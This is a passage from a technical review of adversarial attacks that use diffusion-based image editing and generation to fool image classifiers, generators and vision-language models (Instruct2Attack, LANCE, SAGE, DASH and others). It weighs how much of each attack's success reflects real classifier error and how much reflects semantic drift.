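$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

It is 0 for identical images. Unlike a limit on pixel changes, it allows large changes in pixel values if the features stay similar. The search then maximizes

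$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x_{\text{adv}}) - \lambda\max\big(0,\; d(x_{\text{adv}},x)-\gamma\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked image and $p_y$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class $y$. The LPIPS limit $\gamma$ is 0.3 and the weight $\lambda$ is 100.

The first term grows as the classifier's confidence in the true class falls. The second is a penalty that stays at zero until the image exceeds the limit, then rises steeply. At a distance of 0.35 the penalty is 5, which is about how much the first term grows when the true class's probability drops from nearly 100% to 0.7%. In one test, 28.8% of images exceeded the limit when the penalty's weight $\lambda$ was 10, and none did when it was 100.

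Both arrays start with every value at 1, so the first image is the benign edit. In each iteration the program generates an image, computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ and updates the arrays:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\alpha + 0.1\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\alpha\mathcal{L})\big),$$

and likewise for $\beta$. Every value moves by 0.1 or stays where it is, so ten steps in one direction can switch off the guidance at a position. The search stops as soon as the classifier is wrong and the LPIPS distance is within the limit, or after 200 iterations.

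If an image is still too far from the photograph, a final procedure turns off the text guidance, raises $s_I$ until the image falls within the limit, and then restores as much text guidance as the limit allows. The resulting picture may show hardly any sign of the instruction. The objective never rewards following the instruction, so the search can even remove the snow if that improves the objective.

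### What the snow does without an attack

The most informative control in *Instruct2Attack* is a benign edit, in which Liu and colleagues edited 500 ImageNet photographs with the instruction "make it in snow" and left the two arrays at 1. They then repeated the edit while searching over the text guidance, the image guidance or both. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 and Swin-L, a large vision transformer.

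| Version of the photographs | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Benign snow edit | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Text guidance attacked | 30.4% | 54.2% |
| Image guidance attacked | 25.4% | 36.0% |
| Both attacked | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Snow alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about six points and did not change Swin-L's. The search accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' explanation that the failures reflect a shortage of snowy and night-time scenes in the training data. If unfamiliar weather were the main problem, the ordinary snow edit should have caused many of the same errors.

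The instruction also makes little difference to the full attack. Averaged over all the classifiers and defences in the main experiment, accuracy was 15.4% with "make it a vintage photo" and 17.6% with "make it in snow". The other three instructions gave accuracies between these two.

However, only the snow instruction has a published benign control. A sketch differs from the photographs in ImageNet far more than a snowy scene does, so a benign sketch edit might cause many errors without any search. Without a control, the errors for "make it a sketch painting" can't be divided between the edit itself and the attack.

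Attacking only the text guidance probably carries the least risk of semantic drift, because the image guidance stays at full strength everywhere and the search can only choose where to weaken the instruction. Even so, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 30.4%. Attacking the image guidance as well makes the attack stronger, especially against Swin-L, but that guidance also preserves the object in the photograph. Weakening it around a dog's head may confuse the classifier, or it may change the head itself.

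Comparison with the benign edit can't distinguish these possibilities, because that edit keeps image guidance at full strength. Liu and colleagues don't report a fairer control, which would weaken both kinds of guidance by the same amounts at random positions.

### How much change the LPIPS limit allows

A looser limit makes the attack stronger and the pictures worse. Liu and colleagues measure picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of images with those of a reference set; a higher FID means worse quality. They write that FID falls as the limit rises, but the values they report increase. They ran this test on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with the snow instruction.

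| LPIPS limit | Accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 34.71 |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 44.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 56.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 73.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 80.83 |
| 1.0 (no effective limit) | 0.2% | 82.28 |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise, partly because benign edits have an average distance of 0.29 from their photographs. The attack can thus change a picture about as much as an ordinary edit does. Because the program measures the distance from the original photograph, an attack can leave out the snow and make other changes up to the full limit.

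The result at a limit of 0.1 is better evidence of classifier error than the result at 0.3. The tighter limit keeps the attacked pictures closer to the originals than ordinary snow edits usually are, so most of them probably still show the right object. Even so, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.6% on the unaltered photographs to 15.6%. But the tighter limit also allows only a little snow, so the attack begins to resemble an ordinary search for small adversarial changes.

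### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains a classifier on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Liu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Swin-L, which was then the strongest entry on the ImageNet leaderboard of RobustBench, a public comparison of defences. The model labelled 78.92% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.56% under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, and to 4.98% under Instruct2Attack, averaged over the five instructions.

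Most of that fall probably comes from Instruct2Attack's ability to make larger changes than AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes of about that size. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues test the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which alters the pixels directly under the same LPIPS limit of 0.3. LPA uses neither an instruction nor a diffusion model, yet it reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 1.40%.

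The table compares the attacks on Swin-L. The last column shows a different defence, DiffPure, which cleans the image before the classifier labels it.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | With DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.06% | 78.92% | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 59.56% | 81.02% |
| LPA | 0.00% | 1.40% | 79.86% |
| Instruct2Attack | 8.40% | 4.98% | 55.18% |

LPA was more effective than Instruct2Attack against both the undefended and the adversarially trained network. In this comparison, editing through a diffusion model had an advantage only when DiffPure was applied to the attacked image.

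### What purification reveals about the cause

DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which erases fine adversarial patterns but leaves the larger shapes. In the table above, the attacker searched against the classifier alone, without DiffPure. Swin-L labelled 8.40% of the attacked images correctly before purification and 55.18% after. At least 46.8% of the attacked images were therefore mislabelled by Swin-L at first but still contained enough of the true class for it to recognize after purification.

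Purification is very unlikely to have restored the class by chance, because DiffPure does not receive the label. If the edit had turned a hamster into something else, the purified image would rarely show a hamster again. This is good evidence that a large share of the raw fooling rate consists of classifier errors.

For all six networks, from ResNet-18 to Swin-L, accuracy on attacked images after purification was between 66% and 68% of accuracy on purified ordinary photographs. Some of the lost accuracy may come from pictures that no longer show their labelled class, but some may also come from errors caused by the edits themselves or from adversarial changes that purification did not remove. Purifying the benign edits would show how much the edits contribute, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

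The recovery is also evidence that the attack is not purely semantic. Purification restored the correct label for roughly half of the images, although it would not normally remove snow, darkness or a change of style. In those cases the error must have depended on something more fragile than the visible edit. This may be partly because the search stops at the first wrong prediction, which probably leaves many images just past the classifier's decision boundary, where any small disturbance could correct the label.

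An adaptive attacker includes the purifier in the search. DiffPure is random and its gradient takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues approximated the gradient and averaged it over several random draws. They used 200 photographs, the snow instruction and at most 50 iterations.

| Classifier with DiffPure | Unaltered | Attack ignores DiffPure | Attack includes DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
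| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 43.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 52.5% | 9.0% |
| Swin-B | 80.0% | 52.0% | 20.5% |

Adaptive pixel attacks did much worse. Against Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, PGD (a standard gradient attack on pixels) left accuracy at 68.5%, and LPA left it at 62.5%. Instruct2Attack can evidently find changes that survive purification. Those changes have to be coarser, and coarse changes can also alter what a picture shows. The purification argument can't rule that out here, because the images no longer recover their labels.

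Human labels would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports any. All the accuracy figures measure how often the prediction matches the photograph's original label.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Results on classifiers not used in the search also suggest that many of the images keep their class. When images made to attack one undefended network were given to another, the second network labelled an average of 57.15% correctly, compared with about 80% for the same six networks on unaltered photographs. With a thousand possible labels, a network would seldom give the original label to a picture that no longer showed the object, so at least half of the images probably still showed it.

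Instruct2Attack reduced the average accuracy of adversarially trained networks to 39.90%, from about 71% on unaltered photographs. StAdv, which bends small regions of an image, left accuracy at 60.75%, and LPA left it at about 55%. Liu and colleagues conclude that Instruct2Attack finds weaknesses that different models share. They may be right, but every network's accuracy would also fall if the edits removed objects from the photographs. The attack also transferred best to these adversarially trained networks.

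The paper's most striking example is a set of images made to fool Swin-L, which left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 17.42%. The paper reports this as a success rate of 82.58%, which overstates the effect of the edits because it includes photographs that ResNet-18 mislabels even when they are unaltered. The undefended ResNet-18 mislabels about 30% of unaltered photographs, and the adversarially trained one about 47%.

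The attack also works on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by scene. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 53.70% to 0.61%, or to 29.06% when DiffPure was used. The original labels are less reliable for judging edited images here, because changing the scene can change the correct class. Snow may turn a field into a snowfield, which is a separate class in Places365, and one of GPT-4's instructions was to add a stream, which could make "creek" a correct label.

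### Edits chosen without the classifier

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), the caption-rewriting method that Malik and colleagues compared with their own, never uses the classifier's gradient. The edit itself is the test, much as with the benign snow edit in *Instruct2Attack*.

Prabhu and colleagues first caption each photograph automatically. A version of the language model LLaMA-7B, trained on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5, then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (from photograph to painting, for example). A filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too similar in meaning to the photograph's class, since "dog" might otherwise become "cat". It also discards changes that hardly alter the original phrase.

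Stable Diffusion 1.4 then edits the photograph to match the new caption. It needs two extra techniques because it is not an editing model. One optimizes the blank-prompt embedding at each denoising step until the model can reproduce the photograph. The other reuses attention patterns from the original photograph so that most of the scene stays in place. The program tries several amounts of reuse and uses CLIP to check that the change in the photograph matches the change in the caption, and that the edited photograph resembles the new caption more than the old one.

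The test used 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sleds, seat belts and howler monkeys, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. The controls were photographs reconstructed without edits, and edits in which a simpler language model replaced one random word of the caption.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Random word | LANCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
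| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructions show that passing a photograph through the diffusion model barely lowers accuracy. The edits lowered it by 4.2 to 8.0 points, far less than Instruct2Attack did. ResNet-50 lost about six points, the same as with the benign snow edit, although the photographs and instructions were different. Ordinary edits seem to cause a modest number of errors, and a search with access to the classifier can cause far more.

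Unlike Liu and colleagues, Prabhu and colleagues checked the labels. They read 500 edited captions and found that the filter had 2.8% false positives and 1.6% false negatives. Then 15 people judged 50 edited images, rating realism 4.2 out of 5 and the success of the edit 3.7. They considered the original label still plausible for 95% of the images.

Even if 95% of the edited images still show their class, the drops in accuracy are small enough for the other 5% to matter. If ResNet-50 would have labelled about 80% of the originals of those images correctly, they alone would account for 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. For ConvNeXt, the same calculation gives 4.3 points, slightly more than its entire loss. Fifty images are too few for a precise estimate, so drift could explain most of the drop or little of it. Malik and colleagues' finding that LANCE altered the objects themselves makes drift harder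 to dismiss.

An edit can remove the object that the label names. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of the class "space bar", where changing a typewriter to a stapler also removes the space bar. The editor can also change more than the caption asks for. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" subtly altered her clothes, presumably because the diffusion model associates age with certain outfits. If a classifier then mislabels the edited image, the woman's age may not be the cause.

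Other edits appeared to expose real weaknesses. ResNet-50 recognized a dog sled pulled by huskies, but its confidence fell when the dogs were changed to schnauzers. This error is easy to interpret because the breed doesn't change what a sled is. An error caused by an optimized pattern of 8,192 guidance values can't be explained this way, even when it is genuine.

### Newer image generators and editors

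*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) extends the caption-based approach, but generates new pictures instead of editing photographs. For classification, the method starts from a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", so the source photograph contributes only its label. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, suggests another object, an adjective or a background. Another model filters out implausible captions, and the image generator SDXL produces pictures from the remaining ones.

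An object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find the named object. The program keeps the remaining picture that gives ResNet-50 the highest loss, and the next round adds another edit to its caption. After three rounds, the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

Accuracy fell by about 45% across several image collections, even for classifiers that weren't used to choose the pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues also used ResNet-50 to select LANCE's pictures, but their own three-round pictures were still much harder for the classifiers. Their method took 1.68 minutes of computing per image, compared with 19.35 for LANCE.

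Several differences between the methods confound the comparison. LANCE makes one edit and has to preserve the photograph, while the newer method makes three successive edits and can redraw the whole image. The newer method's drop in accuracy is also measured from real photographs, so any object that SDXL drew badly but the detector accepted counts as a classifier failure. Choosing the image with the highest loss makes such cases more likely to be selected.

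Using a better editor may not change a test's results much, though it should reduce accidental damage to the photograph. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) compares two recent editors, FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It uses the edits to test whether a model's explanation of its answer matches the features it relied on, rather than to fool a classifier. The choice of editor made little difference, possibly because both were good enough for the task.

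Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, use a related editor, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, for an attack that targets a particular wrong label. Like Instruct2Attack, it does not change the wording of the instruction. The starting images are generated pictures of 20 specific objects and animals, such as a particular teapot or dog. At selected denoising steps, the program adds a gradient that makes ResNet-50 more confident in the wrong label.

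A strong gradient of this kind can ruin the main object. Jiang and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, NatADiff, for comparison. At the weaker setting, it produced the chosen wrong label in 31.83% of cases, and a segmentation model detected the intended object both with and without the attack in 68.17% of cases. At the stronger setting, the attack succeeded 98.83% of the time, but the object was detected in both versions in only 51.00% of cases. Since the attack strength changed, much of that drop is probably due to semantic drift.

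Their remedy is to give the attack something other than the main object to alter. The editor first paints a second, less prominent object, which they call a carrier, into the background. They normalize the gradient over the whole picture, so any share that goes to the carrier leaves less for the main object. The carrier resembles the wrong class in one version and belongs to it in another. The table gives results for the method that completes the background before the attack begins.

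| Second object | ResNet-50 predicts the chosen wrong label | Other classifiers rank that label in their top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.33% | 2.17% |
| From a different class | 95.00% | 3.00% |
| From the chosen wrong class | 99.67% | 52.13% |

The high transfer rate in the last row is misleading. If the editor adds a zebra behind a teapot, a classifier that ranks "zebra" among its top five labels is correct. Jiang and colleagues' success rates can be used to estimate how often this happened before the attack. In this version, ResNet-50 ranked the chosen label in its top five for 99.83% of the 600 attacked pictures, so one picture failed. Among pictures whose unattacked version did not already have that label in the top five, the rate was 99.69%. One failure gives that rate only if the group contains about 320 pictures. In the other 280 or so, nearly half of the total, ResNet-50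 ranked the added object's class in its top five before any attack.

Jiang and colleagues also had three people look at each of 5,400 attacked images and choose the main subject from four labels, which included the original object and the attack's target. The majority chose the original object for 5,398 of the images. This is much stronger evidence against semantic drift than an LPIPS limit, though people weren't asked whether the target was also visible.

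The version with a carrier from a different class therefore gives the clearest evidence of classifier error. People still recognized the main object and the editor had not deliberately added the target, but ResNet-50 predicted the target 95% of the time. Other classifiers ranked it in their top five only 3% of the time, so the attack had mostly found a weakness specific to ResNet-50.

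## Searches that use a second judge

The attacks described so far search for images that a classifier mislabels. Researchers who test image generators can use nearly the same search to find images that lack the requested object. Either search can turn up both kinds of failure, so both groups need a second judge, such as another classifier, an object detector or a person, to tell which model failed.

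### Making the generator leave out the object

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, which searches for inputs that make a diffusion model omit the object named in the prompt. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built Instruct2Attack.) Every prompt begins with a template such as "A photo of a cat", which specifies the object to check for. SAGE can change the initial noise, the words after "cat", or a single vector added to the encoded prompt.

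The added vector $v$ starts at zero. At each step the program generates a picture $x$, adds up the probabilities $p_i(x)$ that several image models assign to the requested object, and moves $v$ so as to lower the sum:

$$v \leftarrow v - r\,\alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_v \sum_i p_i(x)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.001. The number $r$ is chosen at random between 0 and 1, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. Liu and colleagues call $v$ a token embedding, but their pseudocode joins it to the output of the text encoder, so in the terms used here it is part of the text embedding. They limit each of its numbers to between −2.5 and 2.5. This limit has no effect, because a search of at most 250 steps can't move any number beyond 0.25.

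The noise stays fixed during this search. Afterwards the program generates 100 pictures from new noises and counts the search as successful only if more than 80% of them fail. This test is much stricter than the one in SD-NAE, where Lin and colleagues needed only one mislabelled picture from one noise.

To find words instead of a vector, SAGE uses the language model LLaMA to propose at least 100 possible next words for the prompt. It then optimizes two vectors, one for the next word and one for a word after that, because a word that does no harm by itself may make the prompt easier to attack one word later. An added term in the objective keeps the next word's vector close to one of LLaMA's proposals. After up to 100 steps, SAGE adds the nearest proposal to the prompt and starts again, for at most ten words. The search found the prompt "A photo of a cat fighting fish", which can grow from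 "A photo of a cat" in this way.

The noise needs a different method, because its gradient almost vanishes as it passes back through the denoising steps. During the search, the program mixes a tenth of the change in the noise directly into the partly denoised picture, 20 steps from the end, which gives the gradient a shorter path. It removes this shortcut before generating the final picture. In a comparison of 256,000 pairs of pictures with and without the shortcut, the predicted class differed in only 0.02% of pairs.

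### Why a single classifier gets the blame

In almost any picture of a cat, small changes in texture can lower one classifier's score, while removing the cat takes a large change. A gradient search makes whichever change lowers the score fastest. If it uses only one weak classifier, it will usually find a picture of a cat that the classifier mislabels long before it finds a picture without a cat. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that most pictures with a high attack score still showed the object.

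With several judges, a search can lower their total score more by leaving the object out of the picture than by fooling one judge. Suppose four models each give "cat" a probability of 0.9, for a sum of 3.6. Fooling one of them completely still leaves 2.7, whereas a picture without a cat can bring the sum close to zero. SAGE depends on this effect, but in ImageNet-D it brought badly drawn pictures into the candidates, and people had to remove them.

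But the judges have to make different mistakes. The first three in SAGE were a vision transformer, the object detector Detectron2 and DAT, a classifier trained to withstand altered images. Together they still failed on drastic changes of style and on adversarial noise, so Liu and colleagues trained a fourth on edge maps, which show only the outlines in a picture. A change in the texture of a cat's fur may mislead the other three, but it leaves the cat's outline largely intact.

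They ran the search 40 times with the edge classifier as an added judge and 40 times without it. People confirmed that the generator was at fault in 13 of the 40 cases without it (32.5%, 95% interval 20–48%) and 31 of the 40 with it (77.5%, 63–88%), a clear difference even in this small test. The searches were otherwise the same, so adding the edge classifier explains why most failures came from the generator instead of the classifiers.

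The main experiment used 20 common objects and 512 runs per setting. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| What the search changes | Method | Success by automatic check | Success by human check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial noise | Plain gradient search | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Initial noise | SAGE | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| Added vector | Random vectors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Added vector | SAGE | 100.0% | 87.5% |
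| Words | Greedy search | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Words | SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |

People confirmed only about one in five of the apparent failures found by plain gradient search over the noise. Of the noises this search found, 75.0% failed a test of whether they could plausibly be ordinary random noise, compared with 12.7% for SAGE and an expected rate of about 5% for genuine random noise. Unusual noise can leave traces in the picture that disturb a classifier but not a person, which may be why so many of these failures were false. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the plain search worked against the full set of judges or a single one, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the gradient shortcut.

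For the word search, the human failure rate is higher than the automatic one because the automatic judges only check for the object. Three people scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the whole prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. For 76.2% of the pictures, all three raters gave the same score or one differed by a single point. With the prompt "A photo of a cat drawing a flower", the automatic judges reported a missing cat in 6% of the pictures, while people rejected 95%, usually because the model had made a drawing of a cat and a flower. "Confirmed" failures here include more than missing objects, so the word search's 59.8% is not a rate of semantic drift in the sense used for the classifier attacks.

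The threshold for prompts was also low, since a prompt counted as a success if more than 10% of its pictures failed. But on average, people rejected 67.5% of the pictures from successful prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### What the generator gets wrong

A single verb causes some of the failures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 typically draws both animals when given the prompt "a cat and fish", but 97% of its pictures for "a cat fighting fish" contain no cat. Replacing "and" with "tracking" in a prompt about a cat and a bear removes the cat from 96% of the pictures.

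The fighting fish is a real kind of fish, and the model consistently drew one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two other generators did not make this mistake. People may find the intended meaning obvious, but the prompt can also refer to the kind of fish, so the raters' verdict depends partly on how they read it. The prompt about a cat tracking a bear is less ambiguous.

Liu and colleagues also tried to identify which part of the generator caused the failures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a CLIP text encoder, while DeepFloyd IF uses T5-XXL, a large language model. On prompts that depend on how a noun relates to a verb, Stable Diffusion failed 90.4% of the time and DeepFloyd 26.5%, which suggests that the CLIP encoder loses the relation before the image network receives it. On prompts with difficult actions, the failure rates were closer, at 66.3% and 50.1%. A third of DeepFloyd's pictures for those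 prompts included all the key objects but in strange or distorted forms, so the image network seems to be at fault there. The two generators differ in more than their text encoders, so this diagnosis is plausible but not certain.

Generators also omit objects when nobody attacks them. For five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile, including umbrellas and cars, the plain template produced unrelated pictures 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE, an older model. An attack that uses one of the older generators to fool a classifier may therefore start with many pictures that don't show the requested class.

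In one variant, SAGE searched for noises that raise the score of a chosen class and found distorted pictures that people couldn't interpret. Two classifiers, including one built to withstand corrupted images, still assigned them to the chosen class with high confidence. One picture was a white texture with black spots, like a Dalmatian's coat. The search was designed to expose failures in one model, but it found failures in both the generator, which drew nothing recognizable, and the classifiers, which mislabeled the pictures.

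### Generator attacks with only one judge

Two other attacks on generators rely on a single classifier to decide that the generator failed. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, change or add words in a prompt while keeping the noun for the requested class. At each open position $k$, the program learns a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary and feeds the generator a weighted blend of their token embeddings $E_i$:

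$$c_k = \sum_i \frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/T\big)}\,E_i.$$

The random numbers $g_{k,i}$ make the search try different words. When the temperature $T$ is low, one weight is close to 1 and the blend is almost a real word. The formula is still differentiable, so a gradient can adjust the scores. Other terms keep the prompt fluent and similar to the original.

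CLIP then labels the picture with one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the generator fails if that label is not the requested class. By this rule, the attack succeeded for 91.1% of classes with short prompts and 81.2% with long ones. Randomly changing words succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%. CLIP also mislabels many ordinary pictures, but Du and colleagues give no failure rate for the unaltered prompts.

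The rule is especially doubtful when the search adds another object. If the prompt is "a photo of a weasel and a elephant" and the picture shows both animals, CLIP can pick the elephant without either model making a serious mistake. In the published examples, the requested object often vanishes or merges with the new one, as when a salmon and a feather become a feather in the shape of a fish. But there was no human count of these cases, so their overall frequency is unknown.

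The search changed the request itself in some of the long prompts. For example, it turned a description of "conch snails" into one of "conch sharks", so a generator that produces a shark has arguably followed its instructions.

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) search for four tokens that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a chosen class. In the hardest version, the tokens go in front of an ordinary prompt for something else. For example, the model draws dogs when a short string of gibberish precedes "a picture of a mountain". The search proposes vectors, replaces each with the nearest real token and generates pictures, so it needs no access to the model's weights.

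Maus and colleagues use the loss $-\log p_{\text{dog}}(x)$, which Lin and colleagues also use to obtain a particular wrong label. But when a prompt asks for a mountain and the classifier predicts "dog", Maus and colleagues attribute the error to the generator, not the classifier. Their only judge is the classifier, a ResNet-18, and a prompt succeeds if "dog" is the most probable label for at least three of five pictures.

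On the hardest task, the better of two search methods succeeded in 25.0% of cases for ordinary ImageNet classes and 37.3% for broader ones such as "aircraft". The search can choose only four tokens, which gives it little control over fine texture, and the same prompt has to work for several noise samples. Both restrictions make it harder to exploit small flaws in the classifier. The published pictures show the intended classes, so most successes are probably genuine, but checking them with a second classifier would have taken little extra work.

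### Making a model report an object that isn't there

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) attacks vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. It asks such a model whether an image contains a certain object and searches for images for which the model wrongly answers yes. The object detector OWLv2 serves as the second judge.

The search minimizes

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{Yes}\mid x)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(x)\big),$$

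where $p_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's confidence that the object is in the image. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" about a leopard would be to draw a leopard. With it, a leopard that the detector finds with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the loss. In one run for the object "pill bottle", the starting picture showed slippers next to furniture and the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.21. After the search the probability was 0.87, while the detector's confidence was still 0.00, so the loss had fallen from 1.56 to 0.14.

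For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. A version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one denoising step turns each description into a picture. Augustin and colleagues then adjust the text embeddings from the model's two text encoders and, more slowly, the initial noise. After 25 optimization steps, the program keeps the picture with the lowest loss. This picture can be far from the original description. For example, one search with a leopard as the object began with cracks in a rock and ended with beads.

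As in any search that uses a generator, the picture *DASH* generates could be an artifact, so *DASH* uses it only as a query. It retrieves the 20 most similar images, according to CLIP, from ReLAION-5B, a revised version of LAION-5B. It discards any in which the detector finds the object with a confidence above 0.1, then keeps the rest only if the attacked model answers yes. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 more neighbours, repeats both tests and groups the remaining images into clusters, which show that the error recurs across similar images.

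The table compares this procedure with one that skips the search and uses the 50 written descriptions as queries. It covers 380 objects.

| Attacked model | From written descriptions | From optimized pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma | 99,300 images in 1,892 clusters | 221,700 images in 3,895 clusters |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 images in 3,632 clusters | 252,000 images in 4,632 clusters |
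| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 images in 2,001 clusters | 133,800 images in 3,229 clusters |

Searches with the optimized pictures found more in every case, including errors that few people would think to look for. PaliGemma reported an apple in photographs of colourful rubber boots and a sausage in photographs of baobab trees. Part of the advantage may come from searching with a picture instead of a sentence, since a picture gives much more detail about what to retrieve. Searching with the 50 unoptimized pictures would have separated this effect from that of the optimization, but Augustin and colleagues report no such test.

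### How far to trust the detector

For each of the 380 objects, people checked ten random images from the set found with the optimized pictures for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of the images and its presence was ambiguous in 7.8%, which leaves 87% as clear errors by PaliGemma. In POPE, a widely used test of the same kind of error, PaliGemma had 137 apparent false alarms. When Augustin and colleagues relabelled them, the object was present in 25.5% and its presence was ambiguous in another 22.6%.

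The low detection threshold helps because missing a leopard makes the program count a correct answer as an error, while wrongly reporting one only loses an image. Most of the misses came from a few objects. For example, the detector didn't count trucks as cars, and it failed to recognize plush mice and coloured eggs. Words with several meanings caused a different problem. For "beehive", one model answered yes to many portraits of women, possibly because a beehive is also a hairstyle.

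The set was built only from images to which PaliGemma answered yes, so a 5.2% error in the labels is small for that model. The error matters more for stronger models such as Llama 3.2-Vision, which answered yes to only 10% of the same images. Llama answers yes to about 80% of images that do contain the named object, so roughly 4 of those 10 percentage points are probably correct answers. The ambiguous images could account for most of the rest. Qwen2-VL-72B answered yes to 15%, so more of its yes answers could be real errors.

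Augustin and colleagues selected images that misled both models and had two people confirm that the object was absent, which left 1,341 images for 70 objects. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the selection, correctly answered no to 77.0% of them, and PaliGemma 2 to 40.9%. The images were chosen for their difficulty and the models date from 2024, so these figures don't estimate how often current models make such errors.

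The wording of the question matters too. Across 11 phrasings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models answered yes for about 80% of the images found for them. PaliGemma answered yes for 71.6% on average, but for only 31% when the question was "Is OBJ in the image?", where OBJ is the object's name. PaliGemma had been trained on that question. Evidently the training made it less likely to answer yes to that wording, but not to questions about the object in general.

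Augustin and colleagues also tried the opposite task, in which the model answers no although the object is visible. They found the detector less reliable there and recommend replacing it for larger experiments. A low detection threshold makes a detector good at ruling an object out but poor at confirming that it is present. Attacks such as SD-NAE face the same difficulty, since their second judge has to confirm that the requested object is present.

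### Stop signs that don't look like stop signs

People can also act as the second judge when an object is supposed to be missing from an image. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) ask image generators for objects without the features people recognize them by. One prompt is for a blue square stop sign with "hello" on it and checkerboard paint, which changes the sign's colour, shape, text and pattern. No program optimizes the prompt. The attack succeeds if a detector still reports a stop sign but people no longer see one. The semantic drift is deliberate, as with the invented fox that a classifier labels "cat".

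Sato and colleagues showed 82 people ordinary and altered pictures. *MAGIC* (2024), which extends the attack, describes their result as high detection rates with signs that remain inconspicuous to people.

The next table shows how often, on average, five object detectors and four classifiers still reported the requested object, for a plain prompt and for one that changes all the defining features.

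| Object and generator | Detectors, plain | Detectors, all changed | Classifiers, plain | Classifiers, all changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire hydrant, DALL·E 2 | 86% | 4% | 94% | 60% |
| Fire hydrant, Stable Diffusion 2 | 82% | 3% | 86% | 38% |
| Fire hydrant, DeepFloyd IF | 96% | 47% | 99% | 85% |
| Horse, DALL·E 2 | 74% | 9% | 60% | 16% |
| Horse, Stable Diffusion 2 | 84% | 53% | 81% | 53% |
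| Horse, DeepFloyd IF | 88% | 26% | 91% | 46% |

(The 91% is the average of the four published rates; the paper prints 61%.)

For the altered hydrants, the classifiers' rates are far higher than the detectors'. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, whereas a detector can report no object at all. Sato and colleagues trained the classifiers on objects cut out of COCO, a photograph collection with 80 kinds of object. A strange blue object on a pavement may look more like a fire hydrant than like any of the other 79. The same applies to stop signs, which the classifiers still recognized in 47% to 78% of pictures with all four features changed. COCO has no class for other road signs, so "stop sign" may be the best label available. The detectors' rates are therefore better evidence of error.

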